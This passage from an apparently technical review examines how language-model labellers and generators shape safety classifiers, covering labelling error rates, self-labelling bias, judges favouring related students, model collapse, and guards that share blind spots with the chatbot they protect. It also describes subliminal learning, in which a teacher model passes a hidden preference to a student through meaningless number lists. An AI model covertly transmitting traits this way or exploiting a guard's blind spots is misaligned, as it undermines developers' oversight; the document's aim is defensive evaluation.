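The second repair prompts the labeller several times with different solved examples and sends a text to a human whenever the answers differ. With these labels, macro F1 reached 74.1 on the tweets and 78.0 on the manifestos, both within 1.5 points of the gold labels. The repair closed about 93% of the gap on each, although Lu and Smith report a recovery of only 60–75% from their repairs in their introduction. The standard deviation on the tweets fell from 5.0 to 0.9, but the share of stable verdicts stayed at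 about 77%.

Lu and Smith don't report how many labels the humans replaced, so we don't know how much human labelling the method needs. If the labeller changed its answer on 5% of the tweets, the method needed little human work. If it did so on 50%, humans labelled half the training set, and replacing the same number of labels at random might have helped nearly as much. A developer who tries the method should count the replacements and include that random control. Labelling each text five times also takes five times the computation.

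### The prompt as part of the labeller

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier research in which minor changes to a prompt shifted a model's labels. Larger changes can alter them drastically. For GuardTrace-VL, which checks a model's reasoning as well as its answer, Xiang and colleagues compared the labels Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave under four prompts with expert labels on 150 training examples. Their full prompt described the task, gave solved examples and asked for a written analysis before the verdict. The other prompts left out one of these elements or used Llama Guard's default prompt. The last column gives the boundary formula's result for the published error rates.

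| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Student's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90.0% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 0.62 |
| No solved examples | 84.7% | 72.3% | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| No written analysis | 79.3% | 60.7% | 84.1% | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard default | 62.0% | 45.7% | 85.7% | 0.01 |

The labeller flagged 41 examples under the full prompt, 5 of them wrongly, and 92 under the default prompt, 50 of them wrongly. Those 50 were about half of the safe examples, so a student trained on the default-prompt labels would flag almost anything that carried the slightest risk. Xiang and colleagues didn't train students on these alternative labels, and 150 examples give only rough boundaries. The published figures also imply between 44 and 49 harmful examples depending on the prompt, so the four tests may not have used exactly the same labels or examples. Neither the small sample nor this discrepancy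 could account for a 28-point fall in accuracy.

The default prompt is a severe test because it was written for ordinary questions and answers, with no reasoning in between. But a developer who reuses a standard safety prompt for a new kind of data would make the same mistake.

Changing the model made less difference, provided the model was capable enough. On the 2,000 examples of the GuardTrace test set, with the same system prompt, GPT-5 was 88.5% accurate, Qwen3-VL-Plus 85.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 83.8%, but the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL was only 52.2% accurate. The ranking also depended on the data. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was almost 6 points more accurate than Qwen3-VL-Plus on one part of the test set and 17 points less accurate on another, so developers need to compare models on the kind of data they want labelled.

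Xiang and colleagues labelled their training data by majority vote of Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-3.2-24B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On 150 test examples, the vote was 95.3% accurate and Qwen3-VL-Plus alone was 96.0% accurate. That is a difference of one example, too small to justify preferring either the vote or a single capable model. Qwen3-VL-Plus scored more than 10 points lower on the main test, so this check probably used a different prompt or an easier task.

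Material that a labeller is told to ignore can still change its labels. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 vision-language models whether phrases in 200 sentences, such as "kicked the bucket", were literal or figurative, and told them to judge the sentence alone and ignore any image.

Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite changed 19.4%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed 11.6%. The changes mostly didn't follow the content of the images. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the meaning shown.

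Agreement with the human majority stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% in all three conditions because the new errors and the new correct answers cancelled out. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the image made no difference. The effect might be smaller for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", since the task had four labels and 71% of the label changes among the seven better models stayed within the literal or the figurative labels. The share of labels that changed ranged from about 10% for GPT-5.2 to about 20% for Mistral-Small-3.2.

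Moderation pipelines often attach an image, a username or earlier messages to the post that the labeller has to judge, so both labellers in a swap test should receive the same context in the same format.

### How far labellers agree on the same images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026), a study of image generators, used four safety classifiers to label the same 7.94 million synthetic images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them as unsafe, ShieldGemma 2 flagged 1.72%, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 2.43% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.76%. The number of images labelled unsafe ranged from about 96,000 to about a million, depending on the classifier.

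Judging by the published rates, ShieldGemma 2 flagged only about 44% of the images that LlavaGuard flagged, and the Stable Diffusion checker and Llama Guard 3 each flagged about a third or less. Of the images that LlavaGuard called safe, ShieldGemma 2 agreed on 98.8%, the Stable Diffusion checker on 97.9% and Llama Guard 3 on 87.5%. But nearly all the images are safe, so two labellers could agree this often on safe images while disagreeing on most violations.

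Llama Guard 3 is not just a stricter version of LlavaGuard, because a stricter version would have flagged nearly all of LlavaGuard's unsafe images along with many others. The two models seem to apply different ideas of what is unsafe, so changing a threshold would not reconcile them, as it could if they ranked images alike and differed only in strictness. The gap was narrower on 1.5 million real photographs, where the four rates ranged from 0.94% to 3.38%, so agreement on one kind of image is a poor guide to agreement on another.

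Friedrich and colleagues also used the four classifiers to judge pictures from the image generators they had trained. For the generator trained on data without any images flagged by LlavaGuard, the share of pictures judged unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. But all four classifiers ranked the generators trained on the full-sized collections in the same order. This agreement is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't make the classifiers interchangeable as labellers, because a student trained on their labels learns how often to flag as well as what to flag first.

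The same study trained generators on 769,000 images that either LlavaGuard alone or all four classifiers had labelled safe. LlavaGuard rated 15.3% of the outputs unsafe when it alone had labelled the training images, and 13.8% when all four classifiers had to agree. The stricter labelling made only a modest difference, but this result for image generators may not hold for safety classifiers. Nobody seems to have tested that directly by training a safety classifier on each of the four sets of labels and comparing the results.

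### Measuring the error rates before training

Comparing labellers takes much less work than comparing writers, because most of it can be done without training a student. People label a sample of the texts or images that the pipeline will process, and each candidate labels the same sample with the exact prompt and context planned for production. The candidate's miss rate and false-flag rate then give the student's likely decision boundary. With 200 harmful and 200 safe items, the standard error is 3.2 points for a miss rate of 30% and 1.5 points for a false-flag rate of 5%. The uncertainty in the miss rate alone puts the boundary between 0.63 and 0.77, so a sample of this size is enough to reject a poor labeller but not to separate two similar ones.

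The developer should also break down the errors by policy category, language and style. Lu and Smith propose training a simple model on a small human-labelled set to predict which texts the labeller will get wrong, so that people can label those texts instead. They haven't tested this, but it could find high-confidence errors that the entropy ranking missed.

If two candidates are still close, the developer can run a full swap test, setting each student's threshold on gold-labelled validation data. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the developer could reject a labeller whose only fault is being too strict, which a different threshold would correct.

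## When a model trains or tests on its own labels

Gold labels are expensive, so a developer may use the same labeller for the training data and the test set. The test then counts the student as correct when it repeats the labeller's mistakes. Labels are self-generated when they come from the model being trained or tested on them, or from a closely related model. They can also cause problems during training. For example, a developer may train a student that shares a base model with its labeller, retrain a classifier on its own labels, or train a chatbot's guard on the chatbot's labels.

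Researchers often skip the validation that would reveal such problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Eight used unvalidated labels from language models throughout, and six more did so in part.

### Why self-labelling raises the score

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that letting models label their own tests can't lower their expected score, averaged over the models. Suppose there are T models, and model *i* gives an item the label *y* with probability pᵢ(y). If one draw from the model supplies the reference label and a second, independent draw supplies its answer, the two match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², summed over the labels. The average score over all models is

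E_self = (1/T) Σᵢ Σ_y pᵢ(y)²

If every model instead answers against labels from each of the T models in turn, the average is

E_cross = (1/T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y pᵢ(y) pⱼ(y)

Subtracting one from the other and collecting the terms into squares gives

E_self − E_cross = (1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so E_self is at least as large as E_cross. They are equal only if all the models give the same probabilities.

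For example, model A labels a prompt "unsafe" with probability 0.9 and "safe" with probability 0.1, while model B's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the chance that each model's answer matches the reference label.

| Model that answers | Labels from A | Labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The self-labelled average is (0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 0.67. The average of all four cells is 0.625, but this includes the self-labelled cells. When only the other model labels the test, the average is 0.58, so the gap from the self-labelled average is 0.09 rather than 0.045.

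The proof holds on average but not for every model. For example, model B does better on A's labels (0.58) than on its own (0.52) because A is more consistent.

These formulas don't use the correct answer. The models' average accuracy is 0.75 if the prompt is unsafe and 0.25 if it is safe, but the self-labelled score is 0.67 in both cases.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. They did this on a benchmark the model had written and labelled, and again on a human-made one. The ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

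Most of this effect came from wrong labels. Replacing only the labels on human-written questions with the model's own raised the ratio by 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. Having the model rephrase the questions in its own style added 0.021 and 0.006. Its choice of topics added 0.025 and 0.008, though OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for the human annotators in that part of the study. The separate effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. None of the tasks concerned safety, but a labeller applying a policy with many borderline cases has at least as many chances to repeat its own mistakes.

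### Agreement is not accuracy

In a swap test the student and the labeller are different models, but the student has learned to imitate the labeller. On a two-class task, the share of items on which the student matches the reference labels is

agreement = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

where *a* is the student's real accuracy, *r* is the accuracy of the reference labels, and *c* is the amount by which the share of items that both get right exceeds a·r, its value if their errors were independent. If both are 90% accurate and their errors are independent, agreement is 82%. If they make exactly the same errors, it is 100%. A score on imperfect labels can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how many errors the two share.

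This can reverse the result of a swap test. Suppose labeller A is 85% accurate, labeller B is 95% accurate, their errors are independent, and each student copies its labeller perfectly.

| Test labels | Student of A | Student of B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 85% | 95% |
| From labeller A | 100% | 81.5% |
| From an unrelated labeller, 90% accurate | 78% | 86% |

A developer who already uses labeller A and scores both students on its labels would reject the better replacement. Scores based on the unrelated model's labels are too low, but they rank the students correctly as long as that model's errors are independent of both students' errors.

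To choose an unrelated test labeller, the developer has to know exactly which model produced the training labels. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers didn't identify their models precisely enough, for example by leaving out the version. They then took an earlier study of hateful tweets that had specified only "GPT-4" and repeated it with three versions of that model, including GPT-4.1. Recall was 82%, 62% and 41%, and accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%. The version with the lowest recall had the highest precision (96%). Two datasets labelled by "GPT-4" may therefore have been labelled quite differently.

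### Judges that favour related students

Some guards write out their reasoning, and developers may use a language model to judge its quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges tend to favour student models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three generators compare the students' answers to two sets of open-ended questions.

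The preference leakage score measures how much higher a student model's win rate is when its own generator is the judge, relative to its average win rate. If a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own generator is the judge and 38% when the rival student's generator is, its average is 50%. Its win rate under its own generator is 12 points above that average, a relative increase of 24%. The score for a pair of students is the mean of their relative increases.

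| Generators, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with a large score include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama apparently have similar preferences, so a judge from another company isn't necessarily free of the same biases. The score compares the judges in a pair only with each other, so it can't show which one is biased.

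A further test with human preferences fills part of that gap. GPT-4 judged comparisons in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna, that was trained on the output of GPT models. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points.

The bias was weaker when the judges were less closely related to the generators. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as generators and Mistral students, the bias score was 23.6% when the generators also acted as judges, 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged. An extra step between generator and student made little difference. When a model trained on a judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, the score was still 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts. A developer who labels data with a guard distilled from GPT-4o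 should therefore not treat GPT-4o as an independent judge of the result.

Diluting the data reduced the bias in proportion to the share of synthetic examples, with no share below which it clearly disappeared.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier identified which generator had trained a student with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic patterns, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

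These percentages don't apply to a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", because its outputs have no style to favour. In a test closer to a labeller's work, the generators only marked which of two existing answers was better, and the student trained on those choices. The score was 5.2%, but the training method also differed, so the smaller score may not be due to the labels alone. For ordinary classifiers, the shared labelling errors that Yuan and colleagues measured are probably the greater danger.

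### The Shieldstral result

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from generated data, and the size of the gain depends on who made the test. The paper's guard model has 3 billion parameters and answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. To generate examples, a language model rewrites a harmless text so that it violates one policy category but not a similar one, and writes a question about each category. The guard should answer "yes" to the question about the violated category and "no" to the other.

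Adding about 4.4 million of these examples to public data changed the results on a validation set as follows:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Public and generated | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 77.6% |

The same language models that generated the training data also generated this validation set. Calvi and colleagues argue that the gain reflects generalisation, because the validation categories have different names and boundaries from those in training. Those differences rule out simple memorisation of the category names, but the student could still benefit from having learned how these particular models write about kidnapping or fraud and how they separate one category from the next.

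The F1 scores also exaggerate the improvement. Before safety training, the base model answered "no" to everything and was 37.8% accurate, so about 62% of the correct answers must be "yes". A classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 77%, well above the student trained on public data and only about 8 points below the one with generated data.

The published figures imply that the share of "no" items wrongly flagged rose from about 8% to about 50%. Much of the gain in F1 therefore came from answering "yes" more often, and lowering the first student's threshold might have produced some of the same gain. Comparing the two students' AUPRC would show how much better the second one ranks the items.

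On Aegis v2, a public safety dataset, the generated data lowered F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%. The final guard blends the weights of both students with those of a general instruction-tuned model. This raised F1 to 88.0% on Aegis v2 and to 88.7% on the validation set, with far fewer false alarms.

Calvi and colleagues also built a separate test set, using different language models to write and check the examples. The final guard had an F1 of 91.3% on it, so the guard also works on text from models that didn't generate its training data. However, they compared training with and without generated data only on the validation set, so the 23-point gain may be smaller on text from other models. Scoring the public-data student on the separate test set would show whether it is, with little extra work. A few hundred human labels would also help, because language models decided which answers were correct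 in both sets.

### A student that shares a base model with its labeller

When student and labeller start from the same model, the student may pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes on a hidden preference through apparently meaningless output. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied this mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a three-digit number or a separator, they trained a student on 10,000 of the lists and asked it for its favourite animal.

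The preference did transfer, but only under narrow conditions. The students trained with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here *r* is the rank, which limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets the correction's size. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

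The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, mattered just as much. In one experiment, the student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in fewer than 1% when tested with Qwen's default prompt. The random seed used to generate the lists also affected the result much more than the training seed, which is another reason to generate new data for each run of a swap test.

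Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way to transmit behaviour. Their explanation is well supported for the open models they tested, but earlier work also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A safety classifier could meet the conditions for subliminal learning. *Shieldstral* trained with LoRA, and guards usually keep the same system message in training and use. But a single "yes" or "no" per example can carry much less hidden information than a long list of numbers. Subliminal learning seems a minor risk for a student trained only on such labels, and a more serious one for a student trained on text or reasoning written by a copy of itself.

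Ordinary labelling errors are probably a bigger concern. A student with the same base model as its labeller represents text much as the labeller does, so it may easily learn mistakes that would be noise to a different model. The developer can check for this by training two students on the same labels, one with the labeller's base model and one with a different base, and counting how many of the labeller's known errors each repeats on gold-labelled items. If the student with the shared base repeats many more and is no more accurate overall, the shared base is doing harm.

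### Retraining a classifier on its own verdicts

Guards need regular updates, and the current version's verdicts are a free source of labels. Repeatedly training text generators on model output can cause model collapse, in which the output becomes less varied and errors build up. Evertz and colleagues found a similar effect in a small code model. They trained it on 50,000 Python samples, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for ten generations.

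Evertz and colleagues used the first model to calculate the perplexity of each generation's code. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Both its average and its spread rose from one generation to the next. This shows that the code drifted away from what the first model would write, but not how much of the code stopped working. The researchers suggest that a detector of software vulnerabilities could lose accuracy in the same way, though they didn't test one. Ten of the 72 papers in their review trained on synthetic data in a way that risked collapse, and none discussed the risk.

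A classifier only labels examples, so when it trains on its own output, the labels can deteriorate but the inputs stay realistic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violations, and each new version learns to flag 97% of what the previous version flagged and nothing else. After ten rounds, its recall is 0.90 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 66%. If the developer tests each version against the labels it trained on, measured recall will be 97% every time.

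Random changes accumulate too. If each retraining shifts the share of flagged posts up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the total shift after ten rounds has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, percentage points.

The developer would see both kinds of drift by testing the classifier after every round on a fixed set of gold-labelled examples that it never trains on. Adding some examples newly labelled by humans each round should limit the drift, because they give the classifier information that didn't come from its predecessor.

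### A guard that learns from the model it protects

A company with a capable chatbot may use it to label the data for that chatbot's own guard. The chatbot and the guard may then fail on the same requests. If the chatbot doesn't recognise a coded request for a weapon as harmful, it will probably answer the request and also label it "safe" in the guard's training data.

Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests, the chatbot wrongly answers 1,000 of them, and the guard has 90% recall. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the chatbot's, it stops 900 of those 1,000 and lets 100 through. If the guard misses exactly the requests that the chatbot answers, all 1,000 get through, even though its recall is still 90%.

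An ordinary benchmark therefore can't reveal this failure, even with gold labels. To detect it, the developer has to measure the guard's recall separately on harmful requests that the chatbot answered. If recall is much lower there than on other harmful requests, the guard and the chatbot share a blind spot. Some gap is likely anyway, because some requests are hard for every model. Comparing the guard with a second one trained on another developer's labels would show how much of the gap comes from self-labelling.

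No lab appears to have published such a comparison for its own safeguards. The preference leakage results suggest that using another version of the same model would help only partly. The match between GPT-4o and Llama shows that even a different company's model may be less independent than it seems.

### Students that outperform their labellers

A student model can outperform the model whose labels it learns from. The student in *HarmAug* had a higher average AUPRC than its labeller, Llama-Guard-3, although it also learned from the existing labels in WildGuardMix.

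One way a student model can become more accurate than its labeller is by averaging out random errors. Suppose a labeller gets 20% of items wrong at random, and the student gives all similar items the verdict that most of them received. With five similar items, the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time, and with 25, about 0.04% of the time. The student has then learned the rule behind the correct labels and can apply it to new items, on which the labeller would still make random mistakes.

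Errors that follow a pattern, such as a labeller missing coded language, don't average out. Suppose a labeller mislabels 20% of requests, 5% because it always gets one kind of request wrong and 15% at random. With enough data, a student model trained on these labels can eliminate nearly all the random errors, but it still learns the consistent ones, so its accuracy stops at 95%.

If the developer tests this student on the labeller's labels, it scores only 85%, because it disagrees with the labeller wherever the labeller made a random mistake. A student that reproduced all the labeller's errors would score 100%, even though its real accuracy would be 80%. Testing on the labeller's labels therefore penalises a student for improving on the labeller.

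A classifier gains little from training on its own labels. It usually gives the same answer to the same item, and its errors follow the pattern it has already learned, so there is little random error for training to average out. Using an unrelated labeller, or several labellers with different weaknesses, leaves more errors that training can average out.

To find out whether a student has become more accurate than its labeller, people need to label only the items on which the two disagree. As in the paired comparison of two students, the other items don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the student and the labeller disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 items, and people check 200 of these and side with the student on 120. The student is then about 2 percentage points more accurate overall, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The errors they share are among the other 9,000 items, so the developer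 also needs gold labels for a sample of those.

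## Combining, filtering and checking generated data

A developer who can't tell which generator is best can use several, then revise and check their output before training. Each step requires extra model calls or human labels, and most steps don't fix errors that all the models share.

### Pooling writers

If ten generators contribute equal shares of the data and one of them softens every harmful request, only a tenth of the harmful examples are affected. *SingGuard-NSFA* uses 74 open models as generators. Its guard protects AI agents, which can run code and use other software, from threats such as prompt injection (text that tries to override the agent's instructions). The generators first produce examples for 185 kinds of risk. In a second round, they produce variations on those examples, and the pipeline keeps about 1,000 per kind of risk, balanced so that no generator dominates.

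The experiments don't measure the benefit of this pool, because no student was trained on a single writer's data. In the nearest comparison, students were trained on the first round, the second round or both, and their scores on the two main benchmarks differed by no more than about 2 points. All 74 models could contribute to either round, so this comparison can't show how the number of writers affected the scores.

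The pool is also less varied than its size suggests, since 30 of the 74 writers are Qwen models. If every writer contributes equally, two examples drawn at random have a 22% chance of coming from the same model family, about the same as in a pool of four or five equally large families. The labelling models, the verifying models and the students' base models were also Qwen models. Related models tend to share errors, so a mistake common to Qwen models could pass through every stage.

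A pool may also do worse than its best generator alone. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, Gemma's examples gave the classifier a clearly better AUPRC than those of the other five generators. Mixing all six might produce a result in between, unless the added variety made up for the weaker examples. Pooling therefore mainly protects a developer from choosing the worst generator. It doesn't fix defects that all the generators share, such as the softened language that Casula and colleagues found in the output of all three they tested. To measure the benefit, a developer can train one classifier on the pool and others on its two or three best generators, with the same number of examples each.

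### Revising the examples

Generated text often has a recognisable style, which the student classifier can use as a shortcut. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained guards for two internal applications at JPMorgan Chase, using real queries as the harmless examples and generated queries as the violations. A student could fit such data by learning to tell real text from generated text, without learning anything about the policy.

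Their pipeline tries to remove the difference in style between real and generated queries. One language model writes violations. A second compares a real query with a generated one, guesses which is generated and explains its guess. A third uses these explanations to rewrite the first model's prompt, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or further changes stop helping.

Lakara and colleagues compared this process with a single pass through the writer. The student was Gemma-3-1B, and the test sets contained only real queries with human labels. The last column gives results for a classifier that labels every query safe, calculated from the class sizes.

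| Task | Measure | One pass | Full pipeline | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic queries | Macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Off-topic queries | Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Prompt injection | Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Prompt injection | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

On off-topic queries, the one-pass student was hardly better than a classifier that never flags anything. The shortcut would explain this, because people write real off-topic queries, and a student that had learned to flag machine-written text would label them safe. The full pipeline's student caught some violations but was still no more accurate than always answering "safe". On prompt injection, both students worked, and the full pipeline corrected about 17 of the 581 verdicts. The study reports one score per condition, so some of these gains could be due to chance.

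When Lakara and colleagues let the second model's prompt change as well, that model drifted from spotting generated text to spotting harmful text, because every generated query in the comparison was a violation. They then kept its prompt fixed. Generating some of the harmless queries too, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does with its twins, would remove this shortcut more directly, but they didn't test this.

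They also never changed the writer, so their results can't show whether revision makes the choice of writer less important. The closest evidence comes from *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026), which studied neither safety nor classification. It compares two pipelines for producing synthetic text that could stand in for private text, using the same four writers in both. The older pipeline gives the writer a general description of the text and selects the results most similar to the real data. The newer one masks personal details in a real text, summarises it and has the writer produce variations on the summary. It then removes results too close to the originals or too predictable. For each combination of pipeline and writer, Ma and Rajtmajer trained a small language model on the output and measured the percentage of next words it predicted correctly.

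| Writer | Reddit, older | Reddit, newer | PubMed, older | PubMed, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4 | 29.4 | 33.2 | 32.4 | 32.9 |
| Range | 11.8 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 23.0 |

The newer pipeline slightly narrowed the gap between generators on both datasets. Most of the change on Reddit came from GPT-4o-mini, which gained 13 points. Without DeepSeek-R1, the range falls from 11.8 to 1.2 on Reddit, but only from 3.4 to 3.2 on PubMed. A better pipeline may therefore help a generator that responds badly to a vague prompt, but not one that is weak for some other reason. These runs had no formal privacy limit. With such a limit, the older pipeline stayed ahead for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4.

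Starting from real text is harder for safety data because the developer lacks real violations. Summarizing a text can also change its label. In Ma and Rajtmajer's checks, the summary kept the sentiment of the original in 86% to 90% of cases. If a rewrite turns a threat into a neutral remark, the text is no longer a violation, so the developer should label it after the last rewrite.

### Letting labellers vote

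Suppose three labellers are each 90% accurate and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the vote is correct whenever at least two of them are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If three labellers are each 90% accurate and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also 90% accurate, and the developer has paid for the same labels three times. Real labellers' errors fall somewhere between identical and independent. If half of each labeller's errors are on items that all three get wrong and the rest are independent, the vote is 94.2% accurate.

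Adding weak labellers to a vote can make it less accurate. A majority vote between one labeller with 90% accuracy and two with 70% is right only 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent, so the best labeller would be more accurate alone. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, a vote of three models did no better than a single capable one.

The direction of the errors also matters. A labeller that misses 30% of harmful items and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones moves the student's decision boundary from 0.50 to 0.69. With three such labellers and independent errors, a majority vote misses 21.6% of harmful items and wrongly flags 0.7% of safe ones, and the boundary is still 0.63. If one of the three instead has the opposite error rates and another gets 15% of each class wrong, the vote misses 6.3% and wrongly flags 6.3%, which returns the boundary to 0.50.

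It helps to combine labellers that err in opposite directions. Kath and colleagues cite work by Zhang (2025) in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML marked too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 marked too much. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts. These models are now old, so a developer would need to measure which way current ones err.

Kath and colleagues also describe a study by Horych (2025) that trained classifiers entirely on consensus labels. Three language models voted on the labels for 48,330 examples of possible media bias. The classifiers performed about as well as those trained on expert labels. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement with the correct labels and accounts for class sizes, they scored 5–9% higher than the models that had labelled their data. This is encouraging, but media bias isn't a safety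 category. The survey also doesn't report results for a classifier trained on one model's labels. Such a classifier can outperform its labeller too, so the voting may have contributed little.

### Keeping or dropping disputed examples

*SafeAtlas-VL* had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o each assign every image a safety label and a harm category, and discarded any image on which the two models disagreed. Both models come from OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between unrelated models would be.

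When the three judge models disagreed about a request or response, the developers kept the item and made the disagreement part of its label. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B labels items "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL-7B and Llama Guard 4-12B use only "safe" and "unsafe". The judges often disagreed. Some disagreement was unavoidable because Qwen3Guard takes only text as input, and the requests were about images.

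The three judges can give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of answers. The developers ran the judges on validation data from two existing datasets, BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, and calculated how often the items that received each combination were labelled unsafe in those datasets. They then grouped the combinations into five levels.

| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
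| Safe core (all judges say safe) | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core (all judges say unsafe) | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Any binary rule would mislabel about half the items in the middle level. The five levels mark these items as uncertain for the student. However, the levels are only as good as the reference labels used to calibrate them, and the source of those labels is unclear. The paper describes them as the benchmarks' binary annotations, but its own comparison of datasets lists both benchmarks as containing only unsafe requests. Those labels would make every level 100% unsafe, so the calibration must have used some other annotation, which may or may not be human.

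Human checks support the order of the levels, but not their exact boundaries. Annotators comparing pairs of items from adjacent levels picked the higher-level item as riskier in 61.8% of cases and called the pair equal in another 22.4%. When the items were at least two levels apart, they picked the higher-level one in 80.2% of cases. In another test, five people assigned levels to 600 items. Their most common answer matched the dataset's original label for 52.5% of the items and the 8-billion-parameter student's prediction for 59.8%. The student had apparently averaged out some of the judges' errors.

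On seven outside tests with images, that student had an average F1 of 79.7%, compared with 73.6% for GuardReasoner-VL-7B and 45.1% for Llama Guard 4, two of the judges that labelled its data. Of the changes the developers tested, training on five levels instead of two brought the largest gain. They didn't train a student on one judge's labels or on the unanimous items alone, so the effect of combining the judges is unknown.

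Dropping items that labellers disagree on makes the remaining labels more accurate but removes the cases that a student model most needs to learn. Suppose a dataset has 9,000 clear items and 1,000 borderline ones. Two labellers with independent errors are each 97% accurate on the clear items and 70% accurate on the borderline ones, and the developer keeps only the items on which they agree.

| | One labeller, all items | Two labellers, agreed items only |
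|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 9,000 | 8,476 |
| Borderline items | 1,000 | 580 |
| Accuracy of all labels | 94.3% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy of borderline labels | 70.0% | 84.5% |

The filter removes 42% of the borderline items and only 6% of the clear ones, so the student has fewer examples of cases where the policy is hard to apply. If the developer applies the same filter to the test set, the score will rise simply because the test has become easier.

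*SingGuard-NSFA* removes borderline cases at two points. It instructs writers in the prompt to leave out ambiguous examples when in doubt, and later filters out any example whose intended label differs from the labeller's. Its benchmarks use a seven-model vote that requires at least four votes for either side. If all seven models return a verdict, one side always has at least four votes, so this rule would accept a 4–3 split just as it would a unanimous decision.

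A developer can avoid losing these cases by training on a probability instead of a firm label. For example, a request in the middle level of *SafeAtlas-VL* could be assigned a 56% probability of being unsafe. Storing each judge's verdict, as *SafeAtlas-VL* does for requests and responses, lets the developer recalculate the levels when better reference labels become available, without running the judges again.

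### Asking the question both ways

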